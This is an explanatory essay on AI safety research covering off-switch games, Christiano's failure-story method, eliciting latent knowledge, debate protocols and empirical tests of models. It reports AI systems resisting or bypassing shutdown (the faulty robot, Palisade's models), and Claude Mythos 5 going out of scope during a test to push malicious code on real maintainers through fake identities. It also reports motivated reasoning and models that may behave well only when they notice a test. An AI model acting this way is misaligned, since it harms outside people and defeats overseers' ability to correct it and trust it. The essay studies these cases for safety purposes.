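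A faulty robot takes the risk whatever the person recommends. If she tells it to shut down, it treats the order as evidence about whether the action is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than the 0 it would get for shutting down, so it carries on. The error does harm in the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and the true value is −50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever instructions the person gives.

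The same error would make the gardening robot read −40 as +40. It would then believe that removing the hedge was worth either 60 or 40, and that an owner who stopped it had probably pressed the wrong button. The theorem about waiting is still true, but this robot doesn't meet one of its conditions, because it no longer thinks that the action could be bad. Since its belief is false, acting on it is no longer good for the owner. Carey argues that a switch is most useful when everything else has gone wrong, so an incentive that disappears when the robot's reward function is wrong can't replace a working switch.

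Carey also tries some repairs. If the programmer hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. This yields 1 from each of the nine sound robots and 0 from the faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route to the risky outcome on which nobody can give a shutdown order, if one exists. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down as well, and the average falls to 0. The programmer could instead reward a robot with exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down, but the result then depends on small details. The faulty robot accepts shutdown if the detour slightly reduces its reward, and takes the detour if it can gain slightly by, for example, reusing the switch's parts.

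Testing the robot's model of its owner may not reveal the mistake. Suppose the robot watches its owner repeatedly choose a good action over a bad one, but uses a single label for both and always does the bad one when it carries out "the action". It will predict her choices perfectly, since she always does what it calls "the action". If the good action is shutting down, the robot can pass a test of its predictions and still never obey an order to shut down.

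Carey prefers a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if much of the rest of the program is wrong. A later paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), proves that no single reward function can satisfy five proposed conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a certain kind. It proposes ranking separate rewards by priority, so that the robot considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out some actions. This would stop a robot from trading safety for a better-kept garden, but a sign error in one of the safety rewards could still do harm.

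### When the robot knows something too

The original game also assumes that the owner knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep a rational human and a shared goal. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has checked the code that would delete the files and knows whether it is of the legacy or the modern kind, which she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

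| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for permission, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. Running version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so she should refuse, while running version 2.0 is worth 2 on average, so she should agree. Overall, this policy is worth 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four payoffs are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant bypasses the switch half the time, even though their payoffs are identical and neither makes mistakes.

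A more general form of the original theorem still holds. Always waiting is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person already knows, even if she doesn't know everything about the situation. Communication can restore this condition. If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had found, she would allow only the two combinations with positive payoffs, and waiting every time would be worth 2.

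It might seem that any extra information for the person would make the assistant defer more. In another version of the example, there are three equally likely operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should wait every time and she should agree only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which she should refuse only on version 1.0. The average rises to 4/3, so the better-informed person gets a better result from an assistant that defers to her less. With the extra information, they can avoid the −5 and still run the code in every other case, but only if she can infer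 from the assistant's waiting that the code is B.

A person who could choose this assistant's policy in advance would choose the one it has, so it isn't obvious that anyone should object to it. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoffs may not capture everything people care about, and that designers may have to choose between higher payoffs and more deference. They also leave open how often such cases arise in practice. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a value-learning system of this general kind does shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better, and that the system knows what the person has observed. The assistant doesn't meet the second, because it can't see the version number.

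A person who discovers that her assistant has run code without asking may not be able to tell why. It might be following the best policy for both of them, or it might have a sign error like Carey's faulty robot. If it ran legacy code on version 2.0, the files are still there and she has lost 1, which could happen with either explanation.

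## Searching for a story in which a safety proposal fails

Carey's robot with the sign error is a failure story, a plausible sequence of events in which a proposed safety method leads to a bad result. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described a way of doing research that consists largely of looking for such stories. Christiano wanted a training algorithm that would not produce an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. The work goes in a loop:

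1. Propose an algorithm.
2. Tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces such an AI, or in which it is too costly to compete with ordinary training.
3. Add detail until the story either seems sound or contradicts itself.
4. If it seems sound, revise the algorithm, or state an assumption about the world that rules the story out. If it contradicts itself, look for another story.

Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, so a researcher can look for failures and revise the algorithm many times before anyone writes code. Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and expected that such an algorithm would still need a lot of experimental work.

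One commenter pointed out that Christiano's method resembles a technique programmers use. The researcher wants to show that some algorithm is safe in every plausible world, but there are too many worlds to consider at once. So the researcher keeps a short list of troublesome worlds, finds an algorithm that is safe in all of them, then looks for a new world where it fails and adds that to the list. In programming, a computer can usually check whether a candidate fails, while Christiano's method relies on people to judge.

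### Three proposals and their failures

Christiano began with an AI that learns from human feedback. It watches the world through cameras and controls some motors. It predicts what the cameras would show if it followed each of many plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to pick plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Under one plan, it would gain influence in ways they can't see and use it to feed the cameras a false picture. That picture can look better than any real future, so the AI chooses that plan.

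Christiano then made the story more specific, with a version in which the AI might be designing a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files in a way that creates security holes nobody would notice. It also sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker, who helps it tamper with the measurements people use to judge the design. None of this contradicted anything Christiano knew about the world, so he moved on to another algorithm.

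Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants, which break a hard question into smaller ones and point out consequences that people would miss. In the failure story, the AI has knowledge that nobody can break up in this way. It has learned physics by testing a vast number of possible models against video and keeping one that fits. This model predicts what the cameras will show and what happens out of sight, such as which code a computer is running. But the search that found it was much larger than any calculation the AI can do when it answers a question, so the assistants can't retrace it. Developers who refuse to rely on the model will lose to competitors who use it, but relying on it brings back the problem of the hacked cameras, because a plan can depend on hidden events that the assistants can't report.

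Imitative generalization is meant to avoid this by searching only among models that a person could understand, perhaps with help, and choosing one that lets the person predict the video well. In Christiano's first story against it, an AI describes the world atom by atom. The AI can read the video from the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it, so its description doesn't need to mention people or cameras. True statements about them would make the description longer without improving its predictions, so a search that favours short descriptions would leave those statements out.

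This story turned out to be inconsistent. The world the AI simulates includes the computer that runs the simulation. Storing one bit takes many atoms, so a computer cannot record the position of each of its own atoms, let alone those of the building around it.

But the AI could use shortcuts for most of the world and still describe it in terms finer-grained than human concepts, or just alien to them. Such an AI would fit inside a computer, and a person reading its description still couldn't find the things they care about. Christiano thought this could probably happen, and went back to revising the algorithm. The contradiction had ruled out a detail that the objection didn't need, much as specifying what the simulated person sees in Bomb leaves one version of MacAskill's objection unanswered.

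### How concrete a story must be

Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Rohin Shah worried that every proposal would then fail to the same objection, that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. Christiano replied that this isn't yet a story, because nothing bad happens in it. "The algorithm failed and then disaster struck" is a story, but someone has to specify which model training produced, why that model did well in training, and what later makes it do harm. A defender of the proposal can object at each step, for example by arguing that another model would have scored higher or been easier to learn, so training would have found that one instead.

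Shah then offered a template in which the AI learns a rule of thumb that works in every situation the developers considered and fails in one they didn't. Christiano answered that this was a good place to start, but that the next step was to say what about the rule and the situation leads to disaster. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to brake when it sees a person, and the warehouse fills with steam. The robot may hit someone, which fits the template, but it hasn't deceived anybody or resisted correction. To turn this into the kind of failure Christiano has in mind, the storyteller must add a goal that the robot pursues and a reason for it to mislead people, and a defender can challenge both.

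Nobody can fill in every detail of a story about a large network, because the network has billions of parameters. Christiano therefore asks for more detail wherever the story seems doubtful, but only a limited number of times. Shah accepted this but said he couldn't apply the method himself, because he didn't share the intuitions Christiano uses to decide when to stop. This is a weakness, because two researchers can disagree about whether a proposal has failed and no calculation would settle it.

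The method also doesn't account for how likely each story is. Another commenter noted that someone can always construct a highly unlikely failure, and asked whether a designer could assume that certain mistakes were rare enough. Christiano's loop allows new assumptions if the researcher states them, but he wanted an algorithm that works without depending on luck. As with Yao's finite audit, finding a bad case doesn't show how often such cases occur. This matters more when a company is choosing between the methods it has than when a researcher is deciding what to work on next, because a method with a known failure story may still be the safest one available.

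Critics also doubted that invented models, such as one that simulates atoms or deduces facts from axioms, are any guide to real networks, which are much messier. Christiano answered that none of the safety methods he had seen relies on the network being complicated. A bigger, messier network is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts.

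If a method is supposed to work on any network, failure on a simple network seems to be strong evidence against it, while success there is only weak evidence that it will work on a real one. But some methods rely on a particular fact about real networks, for example that they store information in a form that is easy to read. An invented network that lacks this feature doesn't refute such a method, but it does show that the method's defenders need experiments to establish that real networks have the feature.

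### Secrets, stories and definitions

Christiano compares the method with the early years of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how an attacker might learn something about a secret and gradually turned those stories into definitions. Suppose a general will send one of two orders, "attack" or "retreat". The cipher has a public encryption key and always turns the same message into the same code. A spy who can't decrypt anything can still learn the order by encrypting both words and seeing which result matches the general's message.

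So it isn't enough to require that nobody can decrypt the message. A stronger definition, semantic security, requires roughly that an attacker with realistic computing power can learn nothing about a message from its encrypted form except its length. To meet this definition, a public-key cipher has to add randomness, so that the same message looks different each time it is encrypted.

The exception for length matters too. "Attack" has six letters and "retreat" has seven, so if the cipher preserves length, the spy can still tell which order the general sent. The proof of security is correct, and the general's plan is no longer secret. (He could make both messages the same length, but the spy might also notice that he sends one order in the morning and the other at night.)

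A commenter asked Christiano why the record of successful attacks on systems with security proofs didn't make him more pessimistic about alignment. He replied that, in his experience, theorists can usually describe such attacks in advance, and that the failures happen mainly because people give security a low priority. He expects that someone with a background in theory could quickly describe attacks that the security proof of almost any practical system fails to rule out.

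A theorist who suspects that an algorithm runs slowly on a particular graph can list every point and line in that graph, but a story about the world always leaves something out. Christiano therefore doesn't expect a proof of safety. He hopes at most for convincing arguments, backed by years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure story.

### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, applied the method to a single problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what a camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or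 tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good.

If an AI can predict what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using those calculations. An obvious way is to train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones.

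"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes its research method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who tries to describe a case in which it fails. To win, the breaker needs a case in which the AI understands the question, has the information to answer it, and still gives a clearly wrong answer. The breaker may also choose how the AI makes its predictions. Here the breaker has the AI use a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and has people reason with a different Bayes net.

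The builder hopes to get a direct translator, a reporter that finds the diamond's location among the AI's variables and restates it in human terms. But training might instead produce a human simulator, a reporter that uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. In the easy cases, the two give identical answers. If the people who supplied the training answers made mistakes, the human simulator would fit those answers better, because it would copy the mistakes. In a hard case, it answers that the diamond is safe whenever a person would be fooled into believing so.

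The builder next proposes letting a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the camera is working. The operator knows it isn't, and labels the case as tampering. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

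The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses only human concepts but reasons more thoroughly than the observer, and so checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it will miss an attack that depends on something no human knows, such as an undiscovered way to corrupt a computer's memory.

If the builder then adds AI assistants that teach people new science, the breaker answers that training a network may find useful patterns more efficiently than any process that also explains them. And if people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best, that net may have no variable for the diamond, which is the same as the repaired objection to imitative generalization.

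### A contest for new proposals

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for methods that would overcome its counterexamples. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal could win if it dealt with every counterexample already published, even if the judges then thought of a new one.

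One winner suggested penalising reporters whose answers jump. An example is a series of robberies in which each thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the untouched diamond. The first thief takes a second to put the screen up, and each later thief takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth robbery the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video, so a person watching would see nothing. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost the same event, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about them, but the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe".

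The judges' counterexample was an AI that represents the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters the list but greatly changes the world it describes. The direct translator's answers would also change abruptly, and the penalty might favour the human simulator.

The contest also shows how the judges applied the standard of plausibility. A common proposal was to reward a reporter for answers that helped a second AI guess what was going on inside the predictor. The judges thought a reporter could almost always cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words, so they gave proposals with this flaw only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked this simple code by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent. The reporter could then hide information only in its answers to questions the video leaves open, including whether anyone had tampered with the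 camera. The judges didn't know whether it could do this efficiently in general. They counted the claim that it could as an extra pessimistic assumption, and awarded prizes to proposals that forced them to make it.

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returned to the vault, seeking a way to tell whether a model predicts that the diamond will really stay there or that someone will tamper with the cameras. The centre hoped to detect when a model produces a normal-looking result by an abnormal mechanism. By 2026 it was working on a different question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one of the centre's researchers, says the idea has mostly been set aside for now because nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

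The centre now tries to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe by analysing the model itself, without assuming that it will behave similarly on new and tested inputs. The researcher illustrates the difference with whole numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion). Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. If 60 out of 100 sampled numbers score +1, extrapolating from the sample gives an estimated average of 0.2 for all the numbers. The alternative starts from an argument that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score is unrelated to another's. The sample then gives no information about the other numbers, whose scores are expected to sum to zero, so the estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. The true average is very close to zero.

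This approach does badly if the starting argument is wrong, but the centre hopes that a better argument will always be available in such cases. Its researchers already have a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. The networks people use are trained, which gives them structure that random ones lack. The researcher admits that the centre doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to account for this structure.

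### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed another way to supervise an AI on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave more true and useful information. The hope is that each debater will expose the flaws in the other's argument.

The proposal rests on an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Suppose someone claims that White can force a win from a chess position. Checking every line of play might take longer than the age of the universe. But if two perfect players play from there, the claim is true exactly when White wins, and a judge who knows only the rules can see who won. In the same way, a judge with a modest amount of time can use a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class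 of problems that need only a modest amount of memory, however long they take. The assumption is that the debaters play perfectly, which requires unlimited computing power.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who would have found those problems hard. Dishonest debaters soon found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For instance, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and let the opponent question that copy later. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its answer.

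The researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that she thinks is as likely to be true as false, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is not, so exactly one of them is false, but neither she nor her opponent knows which. She can then defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement that is as likely to be true as false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

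Her opponent may be certain that F is false, but can only tell the judge that each of the 1,024 claims has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a long, correct argument. Honest arguments in the experiments were also long. Two had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to favour the honest side.

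The theorem about PSPACE is still true, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the false claim at once. Debaters with ordinary limits don't meet that hypothesis, so these debates are counterexamples to the application. Barnes and Christiano concluded that such debaters can establish only what they could have shown by writing out a complete proof of manageable length for the judge to check. (The class of such problems is called MA.)

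### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one for the next round and has to say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She earns a reward in proportion to his error, but only if she gets the direction right. A person judges the last claim.

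Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error is at most 0.01. So Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

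The theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of times the players split a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive Alice's arguments are to mistakes. If Alice answers honestly and two assumptions hold, then on nearly all questions

expected payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does. And for any strategy of Alice's, honest or not, there is a strategy for Bob that ensures

average payoff ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

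where Bob can make η as small as he likes by computing more. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, honesty earns Alice at least 1/256. If she is right only 60% of the time, she can't earn more than 0.6/256 + η, so honesty pays better once η is below about 0.0016.

One assumption is that Alice can correctly answer every smaller question that comes up. The other, stability, requires that if each part of the argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical method, and that 66 of them do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 papers support the method, one mistake is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 50.

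Bob can defeat an unstable argument even if it is correct, so some true answers will lose, but the protocol fails safe. Mathematical proofs are the obvious example of unstable arguments, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the protocol for the rest.

Bob's work also increases steeply with the number of parts, q. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is 10. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong.

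The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability by the probability of each part given the others, while the proof needed the probability of each part on its own. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected the definition. Beth Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that announced the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She was more excited about work on making debate succeed in practice.

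*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol and strengthens the guarantee. Alice now says which parts are true, and Bob either challenges one part or shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses. If she marks 66 of the 99 papers as supportive and her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those marks are false. Bob then has about a 26% chance of picking a false one if he chooses among the 66 at random.

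If she splits each claim into 99 parts three times over, there are 970,299 final claims. But if Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false part at each level, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false final claim, and 191 debates have at least a 95% chance of exposing her. The guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better.

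In both theorems, those verdicts are correct by definition. They might be wrong for the attack on the vault that exploits unknown physics, because the debate could end with a claim about the computer's memory that the judge believes for the same reason the human simulator would report it. Even when Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2021 that debate and similar methods would work as well as anyone hoped, the breaker found a counterexample.

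## Running the scenario with real AI models

In the vault example, the breaker decides how the AI makes its predictions and what it does next. Researchers who run a scenario with a real model only set up the situation, and the model's behaviour may surprise them. One run can show that a model will do something critics thought it never would. But what the run implies for a theorem still depends on interpretation, because someone has to say what in the run stands for the reward function, the shutdown state and the other formal terms.

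A single run also doesn't reveal why the model acted as it did. Suppose a clinic's AI scheduler cancels a patient's appointment after she writes that she is running late and the manager complains about gaps in the diary. Because a model's output varies from run to run, researchers can replay the morning 50 times with the manager's complaint and 50 times without it. If cancellations fall from 41 to 8, most of them depended on the complaint. If the researchers had also deleted the patient's message, they couldn't tell which deletion caused the drop.

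Changing one detail at a time can still mislead researchers. If either message alone is enough to make the scheduler cancel, deleting just one changes nothing, and they may conclude that neither matters. They also need some runs with both messages deleted to check for this.

### Asking the model

The easiest experiment is to describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Thorstad did this with a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The story illustrates what can happen when designers specify a goal and leave out most of what they care about.

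Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. GPT-4o listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and explained that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives. Thorstad concludes that we can't simply assume a future system would understand morality or instructions as poorly as Russell's machine does.

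The answer is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes one. But in Russell's story the machine comes up with the idea of causing tumours itself, while it is looking for a fast method and has the means to carry out the plan. Thorstad's question described the plan and its victims in one sentence, and GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing.

Thorstad also asked GPT-4o about a real experiment, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. GPT-4o rejected that strategy as well, pointing out that the game gives points for chests. The agent in the experiment couldn't answer questions. It failed because of what it had learned to do, and GPT-4o's correct explanation doesn't show that GPT-4o would act on it.

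### An attack on a real developer

An incident in July 2026 made it possible to compare a model's answers with its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic deploys with its general-release models were off.

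In the most serious run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and then submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainers had no connection to the test. It used fake identities to press them to accept the code. They refused, and AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a total of 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

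During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. If that mistake were the only cause of the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's record of its work into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They wrote 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. They let the model continue from there, using a simulator to generate the responses of every website and tool so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 replays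 with no edits, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, choosing the edits at random. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same kinds of summary and asked it directly about the attack.

With about four edits on average, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. If the true rate were below about 89%, a result of 25 out of 25 would occur less than one time in twenty. ("Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one.)

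These replays started from a more accurate summary than the one Mythos 5 had read in July. Järviniemi and colleagues had removed misleading words such as "persona" before they added anything, so the attack didn't depend on those words.

They then kept the 16 edits and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The attack still continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%, but the drop is far too large to be chance. Facts about the victim had changed Mythos 5's answers when it was questioned, but its actions changed only when it was given an order. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would often come from the developer or user, not from a summary of earlier work, and a model might give it more weight in that case.

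### Bad reasons that all point the same way

A different version of the simple explanation could still be true. Perhaps Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked to think about the maintainer, but its own reasoning led it away from that answer as it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues found some support for this when they interrupted the replays after each turn to ask about the maintainer. Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence hadn't changed.

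They also catalogued 15 types of bad argument that models gave for this conclusion. The most common, which appeared in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers keep such a file. Another, which appeared in 34%, was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer had to be part of it. This is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

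Every bad argument in the catalogue supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack could therefore continue. A reasoner that was only careless would presumably make some mistakes in the other direction. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. The catalogue may also overstate the one-sidedness, since poor arguments for a true conclusion are easier to overlook.

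Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Of the seven in the main comparison, all but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If such a small change in wording matters, a single conversation like Thorstad's is a poor guide to how a model will behave.

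The models' private reasoning explicitly addressed harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model.

### When the edit comes early

Anthropic's own replays appear to give a different result. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. When Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning, the figure fell to 13%. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of cases, and in 5% when Anthropic edited the record to show that the model was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests a kind of "momentum" as an explanation and calls the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

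The late replays agree with AISI's, which also began when the attack was well under way. In the early replays, Anthropic intervened sooner than AISI did, and it inserted a thought about harm into the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI inserted facts into a summary. Either difference could explain the drop from 83% to 13%. To separate their effects, researchers would have to try both kinds of edit at both times, as with the clinic's two messages.

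Timing may also explain why Mythos 5.1, the next version of the model, behaved differently in Anthropic's tests and AISI's replays. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 and other newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, but Mythos 5.1 was one of the six models that frequently continued it in AISI's replays. Those replays gave it a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work, with the attack already planned. A model can be prone to continuing another model's plan without being prone to coming up with the plan itself.

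### Why newer models attacked less

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking exercise with a specified target and a record of failed attempts. They counted how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasoning of models that stopped before that point.

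| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
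| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom probably mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it couldn't, so GPT-5.5's rate might well rise if the scenarios made attacking easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could process before the test ended.

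XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the fall from 60% to almost nothing among its models. AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The low numbers therefore don't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when it notices a test.

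Measuring how often a model is aware of a test doesn't settle this, because the model might notice the test and act as it would have anyway. For its report on Mythos 5.2, a more recent model, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. An experiment could estimate the effect by keeping a scenario's temptation fixed and changing only the details that reveal it is a test.

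GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to a real person. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and an attack on someone who doesn't exist harms nobody. The attacks still broke the rules of its task. AISI's researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way about a real developer.

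### Letting itself be switched off

The theorems about shutdown seem easier to test than a story about cancer, because a researcher can give a model a task and then announce that its computer is about to switch off. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, did this in 2025. A language model worked through simple maths problems. Partway through, it read a notice that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. Its instructions were to let the shutdown happen. In the results Palisade first announced, three OpenAI models sometimes interfered with the shutdown anyway: codex-mini in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one.

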